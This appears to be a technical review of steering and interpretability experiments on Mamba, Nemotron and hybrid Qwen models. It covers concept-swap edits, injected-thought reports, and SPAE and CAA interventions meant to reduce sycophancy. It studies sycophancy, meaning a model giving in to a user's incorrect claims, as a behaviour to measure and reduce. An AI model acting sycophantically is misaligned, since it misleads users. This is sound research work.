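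In a test of how much earlier text stays readable, the models read lists of 80 names and places. The score was the number of words already read that appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens found an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron, compared with 2.1 for the lens on Pythia's residual stream. For one list on Mamba-3, the count was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80.

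These counts don't measure how long any one word stays readable. The saved records do not identify the words, so seven readable words could be the seven most recent or be spread across the list. Plotting readability against the number of tokens since each word would show this. Counting similar words that were not on the list would also help, because after many country names a model may predict another, and the lens could then rank Canada highly even if no trace of the earlier "Canada" remained.

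The count also depends on the number of layers examined. When Wang and Reid examined all 63 available layers of Mamba-1 instead of a small subset, the count rose from 0.3 to 7.5 words. Pythia has only 31 such layers, so a word has fewer chances to reach the top five. The counting method also has a large effect. Decomposing the translated state into at most 25 word directions gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. In Wang and Reid's earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a similar change of method raised the count for Qwen3.6-27B from 0.7 to 2.0 words. They concluded that such counts measure the reach of the lens rather than the model's memory.

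Finding a concept in the state with the lens does not show that the model uses it. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent word directions from the state at every edited layer and position. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct, even though the lens had given very good readings of Mamba-2's state. The residual stream may have supplied the same information, or the model may not have needed it.

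*Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for a Mamba-3 model of financial markets, and edits the state to test whether the model uses a concept. The edit adds the difference between two mean states, for instance those after heavy buying and after heavy selling, once in all 13 layers.

### Exchange and sign-guarded edits

Let a be the direction for the concept to remove and b the direction for the one to insert, both of length 1, and let x be the residual stream or the state. With d = b − a, the two edits are

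exchange: x' = x − 2 (d·x / d·d) d

sign-guarded: x' = x + |a·x| d

The exchange swaps the coordinates of x along the two directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues used it on Claude. The sign-guarded edit is Wang and Reid's proposal. If a = (1, 0) stands for Canada and b = (0, 1) for Brazil, the edits have these effects:

| Activation before | After exchange | After guarded edit |
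|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 6) |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−6, 4) |

The exchange helps Brazil only if Canada has the larger coordinate beforehand. In the third and fourth rows it moves the activation towards Canada, and in the second it does nothing. The guarded edit pushes towards Brazil and away from Canada in every row. At a fixed activation, it increases the difference between the two coordinates by

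2 |a·x| (1 − a·b)

which is 6 in the first row. The increase is never negative, but it shrinks as the two directions become more alike.

An older rule, signed transfer, is the guarded formula without the absolute value. It gives the same results in the first three rows but moves (−3, 1) to (0, −2), away from Brazil.

The guarded edit is close to ordinary steering with d as the steering vector. Its multiplier, |a·x|, varies with the activation, so a·x affects only the strength of the edit.

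Wang and Reid applied all these edits at every prompt position, in roughly the middle half of the layers, so edits to the state can accumulate. Their joint edits change the residual stream and the state in the same run, each at full strength.

### Naming the target concept

The naming test gives the model three answered examples, such as a fruit, an instrument and a bird, then asks it to name a member of a category. If the model would name Canada as a country, the edit replaces Canada with a country outside the model's ten most likely answers. The edit succeeds if the new country enters the top five. Wang and Reid used 140 prompts from 14 categories, with up to ten targets for each prompt the model could answer properly.

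| Model | Trials | Exchange | Guarded edit | Exchange, state only | Guarded edit, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 399 | 242 | 298 | – | – |
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 85 | 426 | 31 | 290 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 114 | 333 | 1 | 258 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 207 | 677 | 7 | 662 |
| Nemotron | 621 | 130 | 621 | 0 | 489 |

The first two result columns show results for joint edits on the recurrent models and residual edits on Pythia. The guarded edit raised the success rate from 19 to 96 per cent on Mamba-1 and from 21 to 100 per cent on Nemotron. Editing the state alone succeeded on 65 to 91 per cent of trials, which shows that changing the recurrent state can strongly affect the next word.

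The two formulas produce edits that differ in size as well as direction, so the table does not show which formula would work better with edits of equal size. For the activation (3, 3), the guarded edit has a length of about 4.2 and the exchange has a length of zero. Rescaling the guarded edit to the exchange's length at every site would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

The guarded edit is also not the best choice for every model. Signed transfer in the residual stream succeeded on every trial with both Pythia and Mamba-1. On Mamba-2, signed transfer succeeded on 44 of 335 trials in the residual stream and none in the state, while the guarded edit succeeded on 291 in the residual stream and 258 in the state.

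At a given activation, signed transfer and the guarded edit have equal lengths and differ only where a·x is negative, so negative values must have mattered a great deal in Mamba-2. This is odd if one expects a positive value to mean that the model is representing the word. One possible cause in the residual stream is that many of Mamba-2's word directions share a large common component. An activation that points against this component could have a negative a·x for many words at once, whatever the text is about. The success of the guarded edit therefore shows that pushing towards the new concept works, but not that the state had stored the old one along a.

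Three controls on Mamba-2's state test whether direction matters. Each row gives the number of successes in 335 trials:

| Edit to the state | Full lens | Readout-only lens |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 258 | 188 |
| Guarded, direction reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed small size | 49 | 47 |

With the full lens, the reversed edit lowered the target's rank in every trial. The fixed-size edit changed the state by only about 0.026 per cent at each site, but raised the target's rank in 332 trials and lowered it in none. Random directions produced no successes with any of three seeds. Direction therefore matters on Mamba-2, but so does size, since the fixed-size edit lost about four-fifths of the successes. The result also does not depend on the lenient top-five criterion, because the ordinary guarded edit made the target the most likely token in 203 trials.

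Random edits were almost as ineffective on the other models. When matched in size to the guarded state edit, they succeeded in at most 10 of 728 trials on Mamba-3 and 17 of 621 on Nemotron.

A strong combined edit can still fail in a way neither edit does alone. In one Mamba-1 trial, Brazil began at rank 20. A guarded edit to the residual stream moved it to rank 1, and a guarded edit to the state moved it to rank 2, but the joint edit dropped it to rank 11,560 and made the model output a fragment, "b". The naming test records only the next token, so it does not measure whether the model would write fluent text afterwards.

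### Reporting an injected word

In another test, Wang and Reid insert a word unrelated to the prompt into the model's state. In the prompt, they tell the model that a researcher may have injected a thought and ask whether it detects one. They also supply the start of the answer, which already affirms that there is such a thought, and record whether the next token is the injected word.

The state version of the experiment adds the word's direction from the readout-only lens to the model's state while the model reads the question. Nemotron named the injected word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. In the first trial, the injection moved the word "lightning" from rank 25,338 to rank 1 in Nemotron. When the word was injected into the residual stream instead, Mamba-3 named it in 6 trials, Nemotron in none and Pythia in 2 of 99.

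The gap between state and residual injection on Nemotron is large, but the injections were not effectively the same size. Each one was eight times the average size of the activations at its site, but repeated injections into the state accumulate. With a decay factor of 0.9, their total approaches 80 times the average size of the state, which could overwhelm whatever else the state contains.

It is therefore unclear whether Nemotron produced "lightning" because it was asked about a thought or because the edit made that word likely in any context. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this on Claude by checking other positions in the answer, and found that the injected word became likely where the model reported the thought, but not earlier. Running the same check on Nemotron, and asking it an unrelated question with a definite answer, would help to distinguish a report from a general tendency to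 output the word. The test also supplies the affirmative beginning of the answer, so it cannot show whether a model would notice an injection by itself.

### Naming a concept and using it

Answering a two-hop question requires an unstated intermediate step. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider and ant directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions, such swaps produced the new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

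They also checked that the spider direction did not simply contain the answer "8". Changing the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent of the model's depth earlier than changing the answer directly, which suggests that later layers used the new concept.

Wang and Reid had much less success on 90 similar questions. These are the results with joint edits for the recurrent models and residual edits for Pythia:

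| Model | Exchange, new answer | Guarded edit, new answer | Guarded edit, concept's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 5 | 2 | 72 |
| Mamba-1 | 6 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 7 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron | 15 | 1 | 73 |

When the exchange failed, the model's first token was usually the same as without the edit. The guarded edit more often made the model output the inserted concept itself. In one question about Einstein's first name, the edit replaced Einstein with Newton, so the correct answer became "Isaac", but all four recurrent models output "Newton".

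Flexible generalisation, a related test, applies different functions, such as capital or language, to a concept named in the prompt, such as France. Replacing France with Canada should change the capital to Ottawa. On the recurrent models, joint guarded edits produced the new answer in 4 to 23 of 192 trials and the inserted concept's name in 51 to 131. On Pythia, the guarded edit produced the new answer in 5 trials and the concept's name in 109.

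The way the lens finds a direction, by its average effect on outputting a word, helps explain this failure. A strong push along that direction raises the word's own score even when the answer should be a different word. Suppose that, with an edit of strength m, the old answer has a score of 3, the new answer 2 + m, and the concept's name 3m − 1. The old answer then scores highest at a strength of 0.5, the new answer at 1.2, and the concept's name at 2. There may be only a narrow range of strengths at which the model uses the concept without naming it.

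Different strengths could therefore suit different models. In Claude, doubling the strength of the exchange raised successes on the flexible-generalisation test from 76 to 101 of 192. On Mamba-1, signed transfer in the state succeeded in 12 of 192 trials at normal strength and in none at double strength. Wang and Reid list accumulated edit size and competition between outputs among several possible explanations, but they cannot distinguish between them using the predictions they saved. Measuring the scores of the old answer, the new answer and the concept's name over a range of strengths would distinguish between them.

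A task with known intermediate steps could test more strictly whether a model uses the edited state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trains a model to follow a sequence of moves and report the resulting position, part of which is hidden. A researcher can edit the model's internal representation of the position and check whether later moves start from the edited value. An edit that changes only the next report would fail. In the country example, if the edit had truly replaced Canada with Brazil, the model should give Brazil's capital, language and continent without a separate edit for each answer.

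### When joint edits interfere

Mamba-3 was the only model in which guarded edits to the state alone worked moderately well on two-hop questions. They produced the new answer in 16 of 90 trials, including one where the model already gave that answer without an edit. Random edits of equal size produced the new answer only in that one trial. When Wang and Reid added the guarded residual edit, no trial produced the new answer, and 11 of the 16 answers changed to the inserted concept's name. In one question they replaced an elephant with a snake, so the required answer was "tongue". The state edit alone produced "tongue", but adding the residual edit changed the answer to "snake".

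The residual edit probably accounts for most of this failure. On its own, it gave no new answers on Mamba-3 and produced the concept's name in 63 of 90 trials, close to the joint edit's 74. The residual edit's push towards naming may simply overpower the useful effect of the state edit, which would explain the result without any complicated interaction between the two.

Nemotron provides better evidence of a true interaction between the two edits. Guarded edits produced the new answer in 16 trials through the residual stream, in 5 through the state, and in only 1 through both. In eight of the 16 residual successes, adding the state edit made the model give the concept's name instead of the new answer. If each edit alone is near the useful strength, the two together could exceed it, as in the numerical example. Halving the strength of both edits would test this directly.

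Not all joint edits cause this problem. With signed transfer on Mamba-3, the residual edit succeeded in 3 trials, the state edit in 12 and the joint edit in 14. With exchange, the numbers were 6, 1 and 6. In the older state-steering results, joint effects were also smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but the second edit usually added a little. A researcher editing both sites therefore needs to choose the strengths of the two edits together, because the best setting for each site alone may fail in combination.

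### Comparison with transformers

With the guarded edit, the recurrent models had higher success rates than Pythia on the naming test, even when Wang and Reid edited only the residual stream. Pythia reached 75 per cent, and the others reached 87 to 98 per cent. With signed transfer, Pythia and Mamba-1 both reached 100 per cent, while Mamba-2 fell to 13 per cent. The choice of formula therefore matters at least as much as the choice of architecture, but none of these comparisons used pushes of equal size.

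Pythia is close to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in size, but not to Mamba-3 or Nemotron. The models also differ in training and in what they know. A model that cannot answer a two-hop question in the first place may have no useful intermediate concept to edit. One way to allow for this is to look only at questions the unedited model answered correctly. With signed transfer, again in both sites for the recurrent models, the results are:

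| Model | Correct without an edit, of 90 | New answer among those correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 11 (41%) |
| Nemotron | 49 | 29 (59%) |

Pythia and Mamba-1 are similar in size and knowledge, and their results are nearly identical. Nemotron, a much larger model, does nearly twice as well and falls within the range of the Claude models. This suggests that ability matters more than having a recurrent state, though the groups are small and Mamba-2 is a clear exception. A model can also answer the original question correctly without knowing the new answer. Nemotron's success also came from the residual stream, since signed transfer in its state gave no new answers.

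Making a model output a chosen word by adding the word's lens direction is easy in many other models and does not require a recurrent state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports the effect of adding this direction to the residual stream about halfway up 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, the word became the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, this happened for only 52 per cent of the words at that layer, but for 98.7 per cent at a higher layer.

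Wang and Reid also list Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer and quote its scores from their earlier study. With signed transfer in the residual stream, the model named the target in 85 of 124 trials and gave the new two-hop answer in 47 of 90. It never named an injected word in 101 trials, and the lens found only 0.7 words from the long lists.

But Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid. In the model card for a compressed version, NVIDIA (2026) lists its general type as "Transformers" but then specifies a mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention. The model description that Mirai reproduces for another compressed version lists 16 groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent.

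Pythia is therefore the only pure transformer in the comparison. Qwen has 48 layers of recurrent state that nobody read or edited, so its scores do not show what a model without a recurrent state can do. Its low word count covers only the residual stream, where the lens finds fewer earlier words in Mamba models too. Fitting the state lens to Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers would show whether those states also contain readable words from the lists, and whether an injected word has as strong an effect there as in Nemotron.

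## Adjusting what is written to the state in hybrid models

Wang and Reid's edits add a new direction to the state, whereas a method from He and colleagues changes how strongly a hybrid model writes particular parts of its prompt to its state. The method, SPAE (Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence), weakens a user's unsupported claims and strengthens the evidence supplied with a question. With SPAE, three hybrids from Alibaba's Qwen family became much better at resisting unsupported claims while still using the evidence. However, most of the published results combine changes to the attention layers with changes to the recurrent layers.

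### Claims and evidence in one prompt

A model is sycophantic if it gives in to a user's mistaken claim. He et al. call it stubborn if it keeps its old answer when the prompt contains evidence against it. Reducing one fault can worsen the other. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested several remedies for sycophancy, including activation steering. Remedies that made a model adopt fewer of the user's suggestions also made it adopt fewer from reliable sources. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones.

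He and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, CoPE-Bench, that tests for both faults on the same questions. One question asks when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The model answers 1995 when it sees the question alone. In the hardest version, the prompt also contains a passage altered to support 1987, and the user adds that a professor gave the answer as 2010. The model should follow the passage. Other versions contain only the professor's claim or only the passage, and two controls contain either a claim or a passage that agrees with the model's own answer.

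The test set has 300 questions, half with short answers and half multiple-choice. For each model, He and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly without any additions, which left 182 for Qwen3.5-9B. Pressure following is how often the model gives the user's incorrect answer, and contextual updating is how often it gives the answer in a conflicting passage. Selectivity is contextual updating minus pressure following.

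The benchmark treats supplied text as authoritative even when it is false, and no version pairs a correct claim with a false passage that contradicts it. If one did, SPAE would weaken the correct claim and strengthen the false passage. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows a rule about which source to trust, and provide little evidence of whether it can judge what is true.

### How SPAE adjusts the layers

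SPAE calls the model twice. In the first call, the model copies any user claim word for word, along with the shortest piece of supplied text that answers the question. In the Hall of Fame example, it copied the sentence about the professor (21 tokens) and "September 1987" (6 tokens). A program then finds both pieces in the prompt by exact matching. In the second call, the model answers the original prompt while SPAE adjusts its layers at the matched tokens.

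In an attention layer, SPAE multiplies the weights on the claim by α and rescales all weights so they add up to 1. It then raises the evidence's share of attention by up to δ, but not above τ. The settings for Qwen3.5-9B were α = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.7. Suppose the claim receives 40 per cent of the attention, the evidence 10 per cent and everything else 50 per cent. The first step changes these shares to about 17, 14 and 69 per cent, and the second changes them to about 7, 64 and 29 per cent.

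A Gated DeltaNet layer has no such shares to adjust, so SPAE changes the write gate β:

β' = αβ for a claim token

β' = β + ρ(1 − β) for an evidence token

With α = 0.3, a gate of 0.6 becomes 0.18. With ρ = 0.5, the same gate moves halfway to 1 and becomes 0.8. Amplification changes small gates most, so it has the largest effect on evidence that the model would otherwise barely have stored. At ρ = 0.5, a gate of 0.1 rises to 0.55, while a gate of 0.9 rises only to 0.95.

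These layers scale their keys to length 1, as *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes. In the earlier example, a write without decay moves a stored value of (2, 5) towards (4, 1). Because the keys have length 1, a gate of 0.6 gives (3.2, 2.6), 0.18 gives (2.36, 4.28), and 0.8 gives (3.6, 1.8).

Weakening the write for a claim can also protect the evidence stored from the passage. The claim comes after the passage in these prompts, and under the delta rule a new write erases part of what the layer has stored under the same key. If "2010" and "1987" had the same key, a gate of 0.6 would erase 60 per cent of the earlier entry, while a gate of 0.18 would erase 18 per cent. Nobody has measured how much of SPAE's effect comes from this protection. Hatamizadeh and colleagues proposed separate erase and write gates, which would let a researcher weaken either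 one alone.

SPAE changes the write gates only while the model reads the prompt. The gates return to their normal values during the reply, but the altered state carries the change forward. A single token's write is proportional to its gate, so with α = 0.3 its trace in that layer starts at 30 per cent of its usual size. If later inputs stay the same, the trace stays at 30 per cent of what it would have been throughout the reply. The suppression therefore does not wear off as the state decays, unlike the effect of a one-time edit that adds a direction. In the attention layers, SPAE continues to adjust the weights at every generated token.

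A researcher could also change what a token writes to the state. *WriteSAE* (2026) replaced individual writes in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B with learned patterns. In 89.5 per cent of cases, the learned pattern disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did, and a random pattern disturbed them most. This suggests that the learned patterns capture much of what a write does, but this comparison does not test whether replacing writes can steer behaviour.

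### Results on Qwen3.5-9B

SPAE reduced pressure following from 24.5 to 6.0 per cent and raised contextual updating from 50.5 to 60.2 per cent. Accuracy on the two controls also rose slightly. The results for the separate versions of the questions show where the gains came from:

| Added to the question | Measure | Unmodified | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claim | Follows the claim | 26.4% | 6.6% |
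| Conflicting passage | Follows the passage | 57.1% | 62.1% |
| Both | Follows the claim | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| Both | Follows the passage | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Both | Keeps its own answer | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Correct claim | Answers correctly | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Agreeing passage | Answers correctly | 94.0% | 97.8% |

SPAE improved updating by 5 points when the passage stood alone and by 14 points when there was a competing claim, so it helped mainly by removing the competition. In the joint version, the model kept its own answer about a quarter of the time with or without SPAE.

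The first call was a weak point. On prompts with both a claim and a passage, the model always copied out something as the claim, but copied out evidence only 78 per cent of the time. On prompts with a conflicting passage and no claim, it wrongly marked some text as a claim 7 per cent of the time. The call's instructions also include worked examples laid out much like the benchmark's prompts, so the model may do worse on ordinary conversations.

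He and colleagues also tested a dialogue version, in which the claim and the passage arrive after the model has already answered. On Qwen3.5-9B, a system prompt explaining the difference between evidence and mere belief raised selectivity from 9.0 to 39.0, and SPAE raised it to 56.6, so much of the benefit is available without changing the activations. When the dialogue contained only a passage, SPAE slightly reduced how often the model followed it, from 80.3 to 76.9 per cent. All of the improvement in updating came from dialogues that also contained a claim, where the rate rose from 30.1 to 75.1 per cent.

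### How much the recurrent layers contribute

Qwen3.5-9B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, according to its model card (Qwen, 2026). If SPAE adjusted only the attention layers, the Gated DeltaNet layers would still write the claim into their states at full strength.

The clearest test of the recurrent part varies ρ and keeps all other settings fixed. At ρ = 0, SPAE does not strengthen the evidence in the recurrent layers, though it still does so in the attention layers and still weakens claims in both:

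| ρ | Follows passage, no claim | Follows passage despite a claim | Follows claim despite a passage | Correct with agreeing passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.1% | 44.0% | 22.5% | 94.0% |
| 0 | 59.3% | 59.9% | 4.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | 58.2% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 67.6% | 62.6% | 6.0% | 96.7% |

When the prompt contained no claim, fully opening the write gates added 8.3 points to updating, while the rest of SPAE added 2.2. Strengthening writes to the recurrent state can therefore make the model use a passage more. However, part of the rise could be chance, because 8.3 points is only 15 of the 182 questions, and changing the attention settings at ρ = 0.5 moved the score between 62.1 and 67.0 per cent without a steady trend. When the prompt contained a claim, the effect of ρ was smaller and irregular.

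Suppression has no equivalent test, because a single α controls both kinds of layer. The closest test compares suppression with deletion. He and colleagues set α to 0, which hides the claim from the attention layers and closes the write gates at its tokens. The state still decays at those tokens, so this is not quite the same as removing them. On 52 of 55 short-answer questions with a correct claim, the reply was identical, token for token, to the one the model gave when the claim was deleted from the prompt. Hiding the claim from the attention layers alone did not reproduce deletion, which suggests that the recurrent state carries the claim.

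This evidence is weaker than it looks because the claims agreed with the model's own answers, so the model would usually have given the same short answer without reading them. Incorrect claims would be a harder test. He and colleagues also do not report how many replies matched when they changed only the attention layers, so the contribution of the write gates is unknown.

Changing the write gates is not always useful. For Qwen3.5-4B in dialogue, the settings chosen on the development questions left them unchanged, and selectivity still rose from 25.0 to 49.6.

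### Strong suppression and random tokens

A smaller α makes the model resist incorrect claims more, but eventually lowers its accuracy when the user is right. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, with the amplification settings fixed:

| α | Follows incorrect claims | Correct with a correct claim | Follows passage despite a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 97.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 14.6% | 99.5% | 53.3% |
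| 0.3 | 6.0% | 97.8% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 96.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 92.9% | 68.1% |
| 0 | 1.9% | 92.9% | 68.7% |

He and colleagues chose 0.3 to protect accuracy on the controls. The fall to 92.9 per cent probably reflects some damage, not just the loss of a helpful hint. The model had answered all these questions correctly with no claim in the prompt, so removing the claim perfectly should give 100 per cent accuracy.

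The controls test only for this kind of damage. The study does not measure fluency or performance on unrelated tasks, and the replies were at most a few hundred tokens long. Answers with SPAE took 1.33 times as long as ordinary ones.

To check that the choice of tokens matters, He and colleagues applied SPAE with the same settings to equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives selectivity in percentage points:

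| Model | Architecture | Unmodified | Random tokens | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 21.0 | 12.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | 26.1 | 11.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 41.9 | 33.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Transformer | 44.3 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Transformer | 18.9 | 17.2 | 49.4 |

SPAE helped all five models, but its success depends on finding the right text. Applying it to random tokens lowered selectivity by 8 to 14 points in the hybrids but hardly changed it in the transformers. Recurrent layers may be more easily disturbed, because a token that they write too weakly leaves a lasting gap in the state. But the settings also differed. In Gemma, for example, SPAE strengthened the evidence in only 7 of 30 layers. Changing only the write gates at random tokens would show whether the gate changes cause the drop in selectivity.

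The random tokens were also scattered over the prompt, while claims and pieces of evidence are continuous stretches of text. Altering 21 scattered tokens can damage many phrases at once. A randomly placed stretch of 21 consecutive tokens would be a closer match.

### Contrastive activation addition on the same models

He and colleagues included CAA as a baseline, making theirs one of the few studies to apply it to recent hybrids. For Qwen3.5-9B, they computed the sycophancy vector from 1,000 pairs of answers and tried layers 14 to 18 with multipliers between −2 and 2. For the main comparison, they chose the layer and multiplier that performed best on all the non-neutral versions of the development questions.

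CAA did worse on selectivity than no steering for four of the five models. Three of those four are hybrids. Qwen's model cards for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B describe the same pattern as in Qwen3.5-9B, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The fourth, Gemma 4, is a transformer with no recurrent layers. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and the rest attend to the whole text. Qwen2.5-14B, the only model for which CAA improved selectivity, is also a transformer.

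The last two columns give the change in selectivity when the model always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding) and when it sampled its replies:

| Model | Pressure following | Contextual updating | Change, greedy | Change, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.3% → 32.9% | 50.3% → 52.4% | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5% → 32.1% | 50.5% → 50.0% | −8.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.1% → 17.5% | 57.0% → 55.6% | −3.7 | −0.8 |
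| Gemma-4-26B | 13.8% → 15.9% | 58.1% → 55.5% | −4.7 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.9% → 16.3% | 40.8% → 42.3% | +7.1 | +7.5 |

The results don't show that CAA transfers badly to hybrids. Gemma lost more than two of the hybrids did, and with sampled replies the loss disappeared on Qwen3.5-4B and nearly disappeared on Qwen3.8-27B. The models also differ in size, age and training.

A more basic problem with the Qwen3.5-9B result is that CAA was pushing the model towards sycophancy. The vector points from truthful answers to sycophantic ones, and the selected multiplier was +2. Pressure following rose by 7.6 points, which if anything suggests that the vector worked as intended on a hybrid and that the search selected the wrong sign. The search also excluded a multiplier of zero, so it had to select an intervention even if none helped. When He and colleagues chose the setting using only prompts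 with an incorrect claim, the search still selected a positive multiplier, +0.5, and pressure following was 25.5 per cent. They do not report test results for any negative multiplier on this model.

CAA against sycophancy is unreliable on transformers too. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered three transformers on three datasets. The rank correlation between steering strength and its intended effect averaged −0.12, where steady control would give a value near 1. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector in four transformers whose prompts included stored memories of the user's views. None of their 600 comparisons showed a significant reduction in sycophancy after correction for the number of tests.

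Another steering vector gave the opposite pattern in the dialogue tests. This vector pointed away from yielding to claims and towards using evidence, and He and colleagues added it to one layer. It raised selectivity by about 4 points in each of the three hybrids, by 1.3 points in Qwen2.5-14B and not at all in Gemma. These gains are small, but they show that the apparent disadvantage of hybrids depends on the vector and on how researchers choose its strength.

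The procedure in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which covers four transformers, would provide a better test of transfer. Raj chooses the multiplier with the largest effect among those that keep losses in general ability below a set limit, and allows zero. The study also reports the size of each push relative to the residual stream, so pushes can be compared between models. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 72.7 per cent of the nonzero settings still met both requirements on new data, compared with 37.5 per cent for a limit of 1 point. Applying this procedure to Qwen3.5 would test CAA more fairly, but differences in training would remain. Steering the recurrent and attention outputs separately within one hybrid, as Bosco and Srinivasan did for refusal in Zamba2, avoids those differences because both kinds of layer belong to the same trained model.
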